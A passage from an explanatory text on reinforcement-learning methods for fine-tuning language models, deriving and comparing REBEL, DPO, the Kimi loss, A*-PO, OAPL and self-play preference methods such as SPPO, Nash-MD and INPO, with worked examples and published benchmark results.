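Gao and colleagues show that REBEL's update becomes a natural policy gradient step if the log-ratios are linearised and the regression is solved exactly. REBEL gets a similar effect from ordinary gradient descent, so it doesn't need the Fisher matrix, which would be far too large for a language model.

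Subtraction has a drawback when the trainer sees only a few responses. REBEL's loss stays the same if both responses in a pair lose the same proportion of their probability, so the policy can fit the pair perfectly while moving probability to responses that nobody has scored. Gao and colleagues prove that the fit needs to be accurate only on average over the sampled responses. But their bound for matching a better policy multiplies the average squared error by the largest ratio of a response's probability under that policy to its probability under the distribution that supplies the second response in each pair. If the starting model supplies the second response, this ratio is 20 for a policy that always answers C.

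### DPO: the same subtraction with human comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same idea to human comparisons and keeps the reference policy fixed. It takes the earlier equation for the fixed-reference optimum, $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and puts the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$. The Bradley–Terry model only uses the difference between two rewards, so the normaliser cancels again:

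$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO minimises $-\log P$ for the response people preferred in each comparison. The policy therefore also serves as the reward model, and training needs no new responses. If people choose C over A 73% of the time and C over B 62% of the time, as in the example, DPO with $\beta = 1$ and unlimited comparisons also ends at (0.561, 0.330, 0.109).

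A comparison carries less information than a pair of scores. If the data contain only one comparison between C and A, and C wins, DPO can keep reducing its loss by raising C's odds against A without limit. The loss has a minimum at the right odds only if the data also include enough comparisons in which A beats C. REBEL has a finite target for every pair, but that target is only as accurate as the reward model that supplies it.

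### REBEL's results on summaries and chat

Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models and learned reward models of the same size as the policy. GPT-4 compared 600 summaries from each model with human-written ones:

| Method | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.9% | 28.2% | 45.2% |
| DPO | 42.7% | 53.7% | 68.4% |
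| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% | – |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | – | – | 77.9% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% | 78.1% |

The comparison with iterative DPO is the cleanest because both methods sample pairs from the current policy and score them with the same reward model. Iterative DPO keeps only which response scored higher, so REBEL's lead of seven to eight points suggests that the size of the score difference is useful.

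REBEL leads PPO by less, about three points for the two smaller models, and REBEL also moved slightly further from the starting model. For the largest model, Gao and colleagues copied the PPO and RLOO figures from earlier papers, so the three nearly equal scores don't come from a controlled comparison.

REBEL's advantage in efficiency is clearer. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it took less time and memory per batch than either PPO, which also has to train a value model, or RLOO with four responses per prompt. DPO used less of both but scored much lower.

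For chat, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a learned reward model. They sampled five responses to each prompt and paired the best with the worst. DPO trained on the same pairs as REBEL's first round:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.6% | 22.9% | 22.3 |
| DPO | 41.6% | 44.9% | 34.0 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 41.8% | 48.3% | 34.5 |
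| REBEL, round 2 | 48.5% | 50.0% | 30.4 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 48.1% | 49.7% | 30.0 |

After one round, REBEL was clearly ahead only on the length-adjusted score. The second round helped on AlpacaEval but lowered the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, below DPO's. Gao and colleagues suspect that the policy overfitted the training prompts. Another possible explanation is that it over-optimised the reward model, since each new round with a moving reference compounds the reward model's errors.

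Another chat experiment compared REBEL with APA, an earlier regression method, using OpenChat-3.5 and APA's own learned reward model. REBEL scored higher on length-adjusted AlpacaEval (17.3% to 14.7%) but lower on the unadjusted version (12.8% to 14.2%). Automated judges produced all of these preference results.

### The Kimi loss: using the mean reward

Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, use a simpler way to deal with the log-partition term. They sample a group of responses from the current policy and use the group's mean reward $\bar r$ in place of $\frac{1}{\eta}\log Z_t$. The resulting loss is

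$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)\right)^2\right].$$

Each response's target log-ratio is now just $\eta$ times its advantage. After each iteration, the new policy becomes the reference. Kimi K2's training uses the same loss for tasks with checkable rewards and for open-ended tasks, where the model judges pairs of its own answers. The loss penalises distance from the policy that generated the batch, rather than from a fixed reference. Lambert counts K2 among the models trained without a reference policy, which is true only if "reference" means a fixed one.

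The mean reward is a good substitute when $\eta$ is small. In the example, the mean reward is 0.175, while the correct value is 0.222 with $\eta = 1$ and 0.483 with $\eta = 5$.

This substitution makes the targets inconsistent. With $\eta = 1$, they would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.588, 0.346 and 0.114, which add up to 1.048. No policy can meet all three targets, even with perfect optimisation. The total is never below one, because the mean reward never exceeds the correct value.

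### Why the compromise is cautious

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, work out what the compromise is. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, and $A(y)$ for its advantage. At the minimum of the Kimi loss, every response satisfies

$$\log \rho(y) + \kappa\, \rho(y) = \eta\, A(y),$$

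where $\kappa$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add to one. The exact update subtracts the same amount from every target. The Kimi loss subtracts an amount proportional to the ratio, so it holds back most strongly the responses that are growing fastest.

The same equation describes the solution of a different problem,

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t) - \frac{\kappa}{2\eta}\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t), \qquad \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t) = \sum_y \pi_t(y)\,\big(\rho(y) - 1\big)^2.$$

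The Kimi loss is therefore equivalent to mirror descent with an added chi-squared divergence penalty. The chi-squared divergence grows with the square of the probability ratio, so it penalises large ratios much more than the KL divergence does. Chi-squared preference optimisation adds the same kind of penalty to DPO.

In the example, the extra penalty hardly matters for a small step but matters a great deal for a large one:

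| $\eta$ | Total of the target probabilities | Exact update (A, B, C) | Kimi loss (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 0.57, 0.33, 0.10 |
| 5 | 4.65 | 0.06, 0.27, 0.66 | 0.25, 0.49, 0.26 |

The strength of the extra penalty also depends on the success rate. Suppose a checker gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and $\eta = 10$. If the policy is right 5% of the time, the exact update raises that to 99.9% in a single round, while the Kimi loss raises it to 57%. If the policy starts at 50%, the Kimi loss raises it to 99.7%. The penalty limits the update mainly when few responses succeed, which is also when a trainer can estimate the normaliser least reliably.

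Using the mean reward instead of a normaliser estimated from the group limits how much a single lucky sample can affect the update. When the policy that is right 5% of the time generates a group of 16 responses, there is about a 44% chance that none is correct, and then both methods leave the probabilities alone. If one response is correct, a trainer using the estimated normaliser would try to make each wrong answer about 1,400 times less likely, compared with 1.9 times using the mean reward.

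The drawback is that, in the same group, the Kimi loss has a much higher target for the correct answer, and only the requirement that probabilities add to one keeps the policy from reaching it. Xu and colleagues derive the chi-squared penalty assuming unlimited samples. With 16 samples, the policy could in principle reach the target by taking probability from responses outside the group, so the theorem describes real training only approximately.

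The mean reward also makes the loss easier to minimise. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* notes that the curvature of Kimi-style losses depends on the baseline. For a policy with one adjustable number per response, the loss with the exact mean reward is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a false minimum. With the correct normaliser instead and $\eta = 5$, the loss in the example is not convex around the starting point, even though its minimum is the exact update.

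### The Kimi loss compared with GRPO and GSPO

Xu and colleagues tested the Kimi loss on DAPO's 17,000 maths prompts, with checkable rewards of 1 and −1. They sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and took 16 gradient steps, each on the responses to a different group of 32 prompts. By the last step, the responses came from a policy 15 steps old. They also ran a policy gradient that sampled new responses for every step. The scores are averages over AIME 2024 and 2025, with 32 attempts per problem:

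| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.80% | 32.24% |
| GSPO | 13.75% | 43.96% |
| Policy gradient with fresh samples | 18.49% | – |
| Kimi loss | 19.58% | 44.01% |

The Kimi loss did far better than GRPO on both models. On the smaller model, most of the gain came from AIME 2025, where it scored 19.5% against GRPO's 10.5%. On the larger model, it only matched GSPO, which was ahead on AIME 2024 and behind on AIME 2025.

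The small lead over fresh sampling is probably noise. Xu and colleagues tried three values of $1/\eta$ on the 7-billion-parameter model. The average was 19.58% at both 0.005 and 0.02 but 17.55% at 0.01, and there is no obvious reason why the middle value should be the worst.

But fresh sampling took about 4.6 times as long per token. Nearly all of the difference came from generation, which runs more efficiently when a trainer requests thousands of responses at once, while updating the weights took about the same time. The Kimi loss therefore saved computing time in this experiment, but it did not get more training out of each response, since the trainer used every response only once per batch.

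Fitting the estimated normaliser was highly unstable on the 7-billion-parameter model and sometimes collapsed, even with a much smaller $\eta$. Xu and colleagues also recorded the largest falls in probability during training. These falls were smaller with the Kimi loss and grew as accuracy improved, as the theory predicts.

Some of these settings, however, are far from the theory. When $1/\eta$ is 0.005, a response with an advantage of 1 has a target log-ratio of 200. Sixteen small gradient steps probably don't get close to that target. If they don't, the loss acts mostly like a policy gradient with a mean-reward baseline and no probability ratios, which would explain why $\eta$ had no consistent effect on the scores.

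### A*-PO: estimating the normaliser in advance

The normaliser is an average over the reference policy, so if the reference never changes, a trainer can estimate it once, before training begins. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, call this method A\*-PO. In the first stage, it samples $N$ responses to every training prompt from the reference policy and computes

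$$\hat V(x) = \beta \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}\right),$$

which is an estimate of $\beta \log Z$. The second stage samples one response per prompt from the current policy and minimises

$$\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - \hat V(x)\big)\right)^2.$$

The first stage involves no training and can use fast generation software. The second stage needs neither a value model nor a group of responses.

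Brantley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on competition maths with checkable rewards. These are the results for the largest:

| Method | MATH500 accuracy | AMC 2023 accuracy | Training time | Peak memory | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 74.4% | 55.5% | 20.5 hours | 93% | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 73.2% | 55.9% | 20.2 hours | 78% | 0.172 |
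| REBEL | 74.6% | 56.9% | 14.7 hours | 99% | 0.124 |
| A\*-PO | 76.2% | 56.3% | 11.0 hours | 77% | 0.078 |

The training time for A\*-PO includes both stages. All four methods had similar accuracy, and on the smaller models A\*-PO wasn't the most accurate on MATH500, so its benefit is mainly speed. GRPO sampled only two responses per prompt here, far fewer than in most published recipes, so its baseline was noisy. This newer comparison also supports the older result for REBEL, which was about as accurate as PPO and faster, although it needed the most memory.

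In practice, Brantley and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 in the first stage of A\*-PO and 0.001 in the second. Suppose half of a prompt's responses are correct. The first-stage estimate is then 0.72, so a correct answer scores 0.28 above the estimate and a wrong one 0.72 below it. With 0.001 in both stages, the estimate would be 0.999, and training would consist almost entirely of lowering the probability of wrong answers. Using 0.5 in the first stage gives a more balanced baseline, but the targets no longer correspond to the exact KL-regularised optimum. Like the Kimi loss, A\*-PO gains stability by departing from the correct normaliser.

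### Why stale responses can still be useful

The regression equation holds for each response separately, so the fit doesn't need the probability ratios that a policy gradient needs to correct for responses sampled from an older policy. In the three-response example, a trainer can sample A, B and C in any proportions, and the fit still reaches the exact update as long as all three appear and the normaliser is correct.

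The old policy's probabilities appear in the loss inside a logarithm, not as a weight on the gradient. The earlier 500-token response had a probability ratio of about 145. As an importance weight, this ratio would multiply the response's contribution to the gradient by about 145, whereas a regression loss uses its logarithm, which is about 5.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell et al., 2026) uses this property in a method called OAPL. OAPL has the same loss as A\*-PO, but its reference is the policy that generates the responses. The machines running that policy keep the same weights for a fixed number of gradient steps while training continues elsewhere. The trainer then copies the new weights to them, deletes all the old responses and starts again.

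Ritter and colleagues first used OAPL to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on maths with checkable rewards, copying the model's weights every 50 steps. They compared OAPL with a version of GRPO that used importance weights and responses no more than one step old. OAPL scored higher on three sets of competition problems, and its entropy did not collapse as GRPO's did. Training also remained stable when they copied the model's weights only every 100 steps. The scores are averages of each run's best result on the test problems, which makes both methods look better than they would in normal use.

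Their second experiment used much older responses. They took the base model of DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter programming model trained with a version of GRPO, and sampled eight answers to each of DeepCoder's training problems. They trained on these answers for about 400 gradient steps before generating any more. Then they sampled new answers to 4,000 problems and made four training passes over them. The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with checkable answers. Its training used about 200,000 generated responses, compared with 650,000 for DeepCoder.

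This is better evidence for sample efficiency than the Kimi experiment, because the second round used each response up to four times. But the two models differ in more than the loss. Ritter and colleagues removed problems that the base model never solved, chose the best of four checkpoints on the benchmark, and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%. DeepCoder also generated shorter responses early in training, and counting each of those as half a response reduces its total to 580,000.

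*KARL* (2026) applies OAPL to large mixture-of-experts models that search for information. It reports stable training without importance weights, expert replay or discarding stale data, all of which other developers have used to stabilise GRPO on such models. Developers can also reuse a large batch to test several training settings on the same responses.

### What limits the reuse

Repeated training on a batch can only bring the policy closer to that batch's target, which in the example has an expected reward of 0.274 with $\eta = 1$. To get a higher expected reward, the trainer has to either change the reference and generate new responses, or choose a larger $\eta$ and rely more heavily on a poorly estimated normaliser.

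The responses used to estimate a policy's normaliser also have to come from that policy, so OAPL deletes its old responses whenever it copies the weights. An average over responses from several policies would not estimate the normaliser of any one of them.

The proportions of the responses in the data affect the result only when the policy can't fit every target. With $\eta = 5$, the Kimi loss gives C a probability of 0.26 if the starting model generates the samples, but 0.49 if the trainer samples A, B and C equally often. A language model can never fit every target exactly because its responses share weights, so stale data can bias the result even without probability ratios.

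Reusing old responses also can't supply good ones that the old policy never produced. If every response in a group is wrong, their rewards are equal, so the Kimi loss and OAPL both give them a target log-ratio of zero. Training on that group only pulls the policy back towards the one that generated it. Brantley and colleagues' theory likewise assumes that the base model has some minimum chance of solving each problem.

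OAPL's published settings suggest that it depends less on the exact normaliser than its derivation implies. For the maths runs, Ritter and colleagues searched over values of 1 and 5 for the $\beta$ in the normaliser estimate, and 0.01 and 0.001 for the $\beta$ in the loss. If half of a group's answers are correct, the estimate is between 0.52 and 0.62, compared with a mean reward of 0.50. OAPL's advantages are then similar to those in the Kimi loss, and the small $\beta$ in its loss makes the penalty for moving away from the old policy weak.

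It is also unclear whether a regression loss can fully replace other safeguards. Kimi's developers use one but still drop the gradients of tokens that have drifted too far, the kind of rule that *KARL* found unnecessary. Nobody has tested such long delays with a reward model trained on human preferences, where the trainer would also risk taking hundreds of steps towards the reward model's errors before seeing any new responses.

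## Learning from comparisons without a reward: multiplicative updates in self-play

All the update rules so far assume that each response has a score, even DPO, which never computes the score separately. But people only supply comparisons, and some sets of comparisons don't fit any scores. A trainer can then replace the reward with a win rate, which measures how often a response beats the policy's own responses. The multiplicative update still works with win rates, but its guarantee now covers the average of all the policies in a run, and the latest policy may keep cycling instead of converging.

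### When no reward fits the comparisons

Suppose the starting model still gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, but people now prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible.

The scores the reward model learns depend on which pairs people compared. If they compared every pair equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, and the policy has nothing to learn. If nobody compared A with C, the model fits odds of 4 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, which imply odds of 16 to 1 for A over C. The model therefore predicts that A beats C 94% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Without a KL penalty, training on this reward ends with a policy that always answers A and loses to C 80% of the time.

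A population can have cyclic preferences even if every person in it is consistent. If three equal groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The three majorities can't average more than two thirds when everyone is consistent, because a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences. A cycle with three 80% majorities therefore requires people, or automated judges, whose own choices are inconsistent. This section's example uses 80% to make the effects easier to see.

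### The preference game and its equilibrium

Let $P(y \succ y')$ be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response $y$ to $y'$. The win rate of $y$ against a policy $\pi$, written $P(y \succ \pi)$, is the average of this probability when $y'$ comes from $\pi$. The win rate of one policy against another, $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, is the average when $y$ comes from $\pi$ and $y'$ comes from $\pi'$.

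In the preference game, two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is their policy's win rate against the other. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching. The game treats both players alike, so there is an equilibrium in which they use the same policy:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

No other policy wins more than half of its comparisons with $\pi^*$. In the example, the equilibrium policy gives each response one third of the time, so every response has a win rate of (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.5 against it.

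Such a policy always exists, even when the preferences contain cycles. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from social choice theory, where it is called the minimax winner. When a reward explains the preferences, the minimax winner is the policy that maximises it, so the game includes ordinary RLHF without a penalty as a special case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with the first analysis of RLHF as a game of this kind.

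Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the equilibrium also represents a divided population better. In their example, three groups each care about a different pair of responses, and their combined preferences form a cycle. If the groups are 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three responses 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. A reward model would score one response slightly higher, and the policy would then give only that response. A small change in group sizes could switch the policy to a different response but would barely change the equilibrium.

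### The policy circles

In self-play, the policy's opponent is a copy of itself. Each round multiplies every response's probability by the exponential of its win rate against the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}.$$

This is exponential weights with a reward that changes as the policy changes. Against the starting model, the win rates are 0.56 for A, 0.305 for B and 0.635 for C. With a step size of 2, the policy develops as follows:

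| Round | Policy (A, B, C) | Average of the policies so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.77, 0.17, 0.06 | 0.74, 0.21, 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.11, 0.09 | 0.76, 0.17, 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.80, 0.07, 0.13 | 0.77, 0.15, 0.08 |
| 11 | 0.07, 0.06, 0.87 | 0.51, 0.07, 0.42 |
| 21 | 0.04, 0.91, 0.05 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.43 |
| 28 | 0.68, 0.31, 0.004 | 0.29, 0.38, 0.33 |

While A is common, C does well because it beats A. Once C is common, B does well, and once B is common, A does well again. After 28 rounds the policy has completed one cycle. Stopping at round 21 would give a model that answers B 91% of the time and loses to A in 76% of comparisons. The average of the policies up to round 28 gives each response a probability much closer to one third, and no response beats it more than 52% of the time.

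The average does well because of how the updates change the log-probabilities. With this step size, each round changes the logarithm of A's odds against C by $0.6\,(3b - 1)$, where $b$ is B's probability. If those odds return to their old value after a full circle, the changes sum to zero, so B's average probability over the circle is exactly one third. By the same argument, A and C also average one third.

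The policy itself moves further from equilibrium in every round. The win rates of A, B and C always average 0.5, so each round changes the average of their three log-probabilities by $\eta/2 - \log Z$, where $Z$ is the normaliser. A policy's win rate against itself is also 0.5, so $\log Z$ is at least $\eta/2$ and the average log-probability never rises. That average is highest at the equilibrium, where A, B and C each have probability one third. Over the 28 rounds, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy grows from 0.48 to 1.22. A smaller step slows this drift but doesn't reverse it.

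### Why the average policy is hard to beat

The guarantee for the average follows from the regret bound for exponential weights. The policy wins exactly half of its comparisons with itself in every round, so its regret relative to any fixed policy $u$ is the sum of $P(u \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12$ over the rounds. Win rates are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so $u$'s average win rate against the policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ equals its win rate against their average $\bar\pi$. Therefore

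$$P(u \succ \bar\pi) \;\le\; \frac12 + \frac{\text{regret after } T \text{ rounds}}{T}.$$

The earlier bound on the example's regret over 1,000 rounds was 39 with the best step size, so no policy can win more than 53.9% of its comparisons with the average policy. With a constant step size, the bound on this win rate stays above 50% however many rounds are run.

The usual way to compute an equilibrium is to train two players against each other, which takes more memory and can be unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that training one player against itself is enough. Two copies of a deterministic algorithm that start from the same policy receive the same payoffs, so they make the same updates and their policies stay identical. The proof holds for any algorithm whose average regret goes to zero.

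The average policy is awkward to use with a language model. To sample from it, a developer would have to keep the weights from every round and pick one version at random for each response. Averaging the weights instead generally gives a different policy.

### Swamy and colleagues: win rates as rewards

The practical version of SPO, Swamy and colleagues' method, keeps a queue of 10 to 100 recent attempts at a task. Each new attempt's reward is its win rate against those in the queue, and a standard algorithm such as PPO trains the policy on these rewards. SPO returns the policy that scores best on validation data rather than an average of the policies.

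The experiments compared SPO with a policy trained on a reward model that was updated with new comparisons throughout training. They used small choice problems and simulated robots, with programs supplying the preferences. In one test, three simulated groups each had consistent preferences, but their combined preferences formed a cycle over three options. SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly for a range of group sizes, while the policy trained on the reward model usually settled on a single option.

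When a true reward determined every preference, SPO matched or beat the reward model. When preferences were randomly flipped, it did about as well on some tasks but noticeably worse on others, probably because a reward model averages out noise over many comparisons. Human labels are noisy too, so this is a reason to keep the reward model when a reward would fit the preferences reasonably well.

The theory for many-step tasks is of little use for language models. Swamy and colleagues' bound on the gap after $T$ rounds is $8H\sqrt{\log|A|/T}$ for $H$ decisions with $|A|$ options each. For 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound is uninformative until about 180 million rounds. They also note that a queue doesn't work when prompts differ, because responses to different prompts can't be compared. The trainer has to sample several responses to each prompt instead.

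### SPPO: fitting the win-rate update by squared loss

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, apply the update to language models. Their method, SPPO, samples five responses to each prompt and has a preference model compare them all. It then fits each chosen response's log-ratio to its estimated win rate $\hat P$:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \frac12\Big)\right)^2.$$

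This loss subtracts $\eta/2$ where the exact update would subtract $\log Z$. In the first round of the example, these are 1 and 1.024. A policy's responses always have a mean win rate of one half against the policy itself, so $\eta/2$ is $\eta$ times the mean win rate. The loss is therefore the Kimi loss with win rates in place of rewards, though it was published about a year earlier. So, like the Kimi loss, it should hold back large probability ratios more than the exact update does.

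Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 in three rounds, using about 60,000 prompts in total. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters trained on human comparisons, stood in for people. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers with its own:

| Model | Win rate adjusted for length | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 |
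| Iterative IPO, round 3 | 20.1% | 22.5% | 2,760 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 22.3% | 23.4% | 2,189 |
| Snorkel's iterative DPO model | 26.4% | 30.2% | 2,736 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.5% | 31.0% | 2,163 |

IPO is a relative of DPO that fits the difference between two log-ratios to a fixed target. SPPO beats the DPO model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves by six points, but it beats the DPO model that the company Snorkel had already published, using the same prompts and PairRM, by only two. SPPO also raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 38.8%.

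SPPO did less damage to other skills. After three rounds, accuracy on the school maths problems of GSM8K had fallen from 41.9% to 32.3% with DPO, but was 42.7% with SPPO. When PairRM judged the final models, however, it preferred IPO's answers to SPPO's. Wu and colleagues think the IPO model had learned to exploit PairRM's preference for long answers. This is over-optimisation, so replacing the reward model with a preference model doesn't remove the problem.

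The experiments depart considerably from the game theory. Wu and colleagues trained on only the best and worst of the five responses and used a step size of 1,000. At that step size, a response with an 80% win rate has a target log-ratio of 300, so SPPO, like the Kimi loss with a large step size, probably acts more like a policy gradient. Wu and colleagues also offer this interpretation. The precise win rate also mattered little, since estimating it from only the best and worst responses gave a final score of 28.3%, compared with 28.5% using all five.

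### Nash-MD: a game with a penalty

Munos and colleagues want the final policy to converge, so that nobody needs to store the earlier ones. They change the game by penalising both players for leaving the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

This game has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies with the quantal response equilibrium from economics. It satisfies $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\beta}$, which is the usual optimum under a KL penalty when the reward is the win rate.

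The penalty changes the equilibrium itself, as well as the path the updates take to reach it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the example's equilibrium is about (0.60, 0.13, 0.28), and a policy that always answers C would win 64% of its comparisons against this equilibrium policy. With $\beta = 0.01$, the equilibrium is about (0.35, 0.30, 0.34), close to the one without a penalty.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, first mixes the current policy with the starting model and then makes a multiplicative update from the mixture, using win rates against the mixture:

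$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\, \pi_0(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}.$$

They prove that each round satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; (1 - \eta\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) + 2\eta^2.$$

Mixing in the starting model shrinks the distance by a factor of $1 - \eta\beta$, and the term $2\eta^2$ accounts for overshooting. Without a penalty, the factor is 1 and nothing counteracts the circling. With a step size that shrinks during training, the distance after $T$ rounds is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. For $\beta = 0.1$, it takes about 80,000 rounds for this bound to guarantee a KL divergence of at most 0.01.

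The mixture's normaliser is intractable for a language model, so Nash-MD samples from an approximate mixture instead. It compares the policy's response with the sampled one and uses the result in a policy gradient.

Munos and colleagues tried this on summaries of Reddit posts with a learned preference model. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, compared the results with those of an ordinary RLHF model:

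| Opponent during training | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| The current policy (plain self-play) | 48.9% |
| Mixture with 12.5% weight on the starting model | 59.8% |
| Mixture with 25% weight | 51.9% |
| Mixture with 37.5% weight | 56.1% |
| Mixture with 50% weight | 50.1% |
| The starting model alone | 14.8% |

Some mixing seems to help, but the scores vary too much to identify a best weight. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison with RLHF isn't fair to either method, since the two learned from different models of human preference and nobody tuned the settings carefully.

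They also tested opponents based on a moving average of past weights. Using the averaged weights as the final model gave win rates against RLHF of 47.7% and 51.0% in two runs, compared with 46.8% and 32.0% for the last policy. This fits the theory that averages are safer than last iterates, although averaging the weights doesn't give the average policy that the theorem describes.

### INPO: using wins and losses directly

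Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, keep the penalised game but let the policy play against itself. (This Zhang is not the Zhang of the study of KL gradients.) In the notation used here, their method, INPO, aims for

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\, \pi_0(y)^{\eta\beta}\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}.$$

In the example with $\eta = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this update makes the policy spiral inwards. After 28 rounds the policy is (0.60, 0.12, 0.28), almost exactly the penalised equilibrium, whereas the policy updated without a penalty has just completed its first circle.

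Like REBEL, INPO cancels the normaliser by subtracting one response's equation from another's. It also avoids estimating win rates. If both responses in a pair come from the current policy, each is a random opponent for the other, so a single win or loss is already an unbiased sample of the win rate. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, INPO minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \eta\beta \log\frac{\pi_0(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_l)} - (1-\eta\beta)\log\frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)} - \frac{\eta}{2}\right)^2.$$

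Every winner has the same target, but a response that wins more often is pushed up more often. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, minimising this loss gives the update above.

They trained a supervised model based on Llama 3 8B for three rounds. For each prompt, the policy generated eight responses, and a knockout tournament of eleven comparisons found the best and the worst. Comparing every pair would have taken 28. The judge during training was either a preference model or a Bradley–Terry reward model, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the final answers:

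| Method | Judge during training | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Iterative DPO | preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

INPO's lead over SPPO shrank from 9.8 points to 2.6 on AlpacaEval when training began from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through RLHF.

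Zhang and colleagues prove that the final policy of the exact update converges at a rate of $1/T$, assuming that no response's log-ratio to the starting model exceeds a fixed limit. This doesn't explain their results, because their settings correspond to a step size of 200 and $\beta = 0.0017$, for which the bound on the KL divergence after three rounds is at least 2.9 million. Choosing the best and worst of eight responses also invalidates the argument for using single wins and losses, because neither response is then a random opponent. Setting $\beta$ to zero, which removes the basis for last-iterate convergence, lowered INPO's AlpacaEval score by only one to two points, perhaps because three rounds are too few for circling to do much harm.

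### Reaching the unpenalised equilibrium

A fixed penalty makes the final policy converge, but to a compromise with the starting model. Other methods aim to stop the circling without that compromise.

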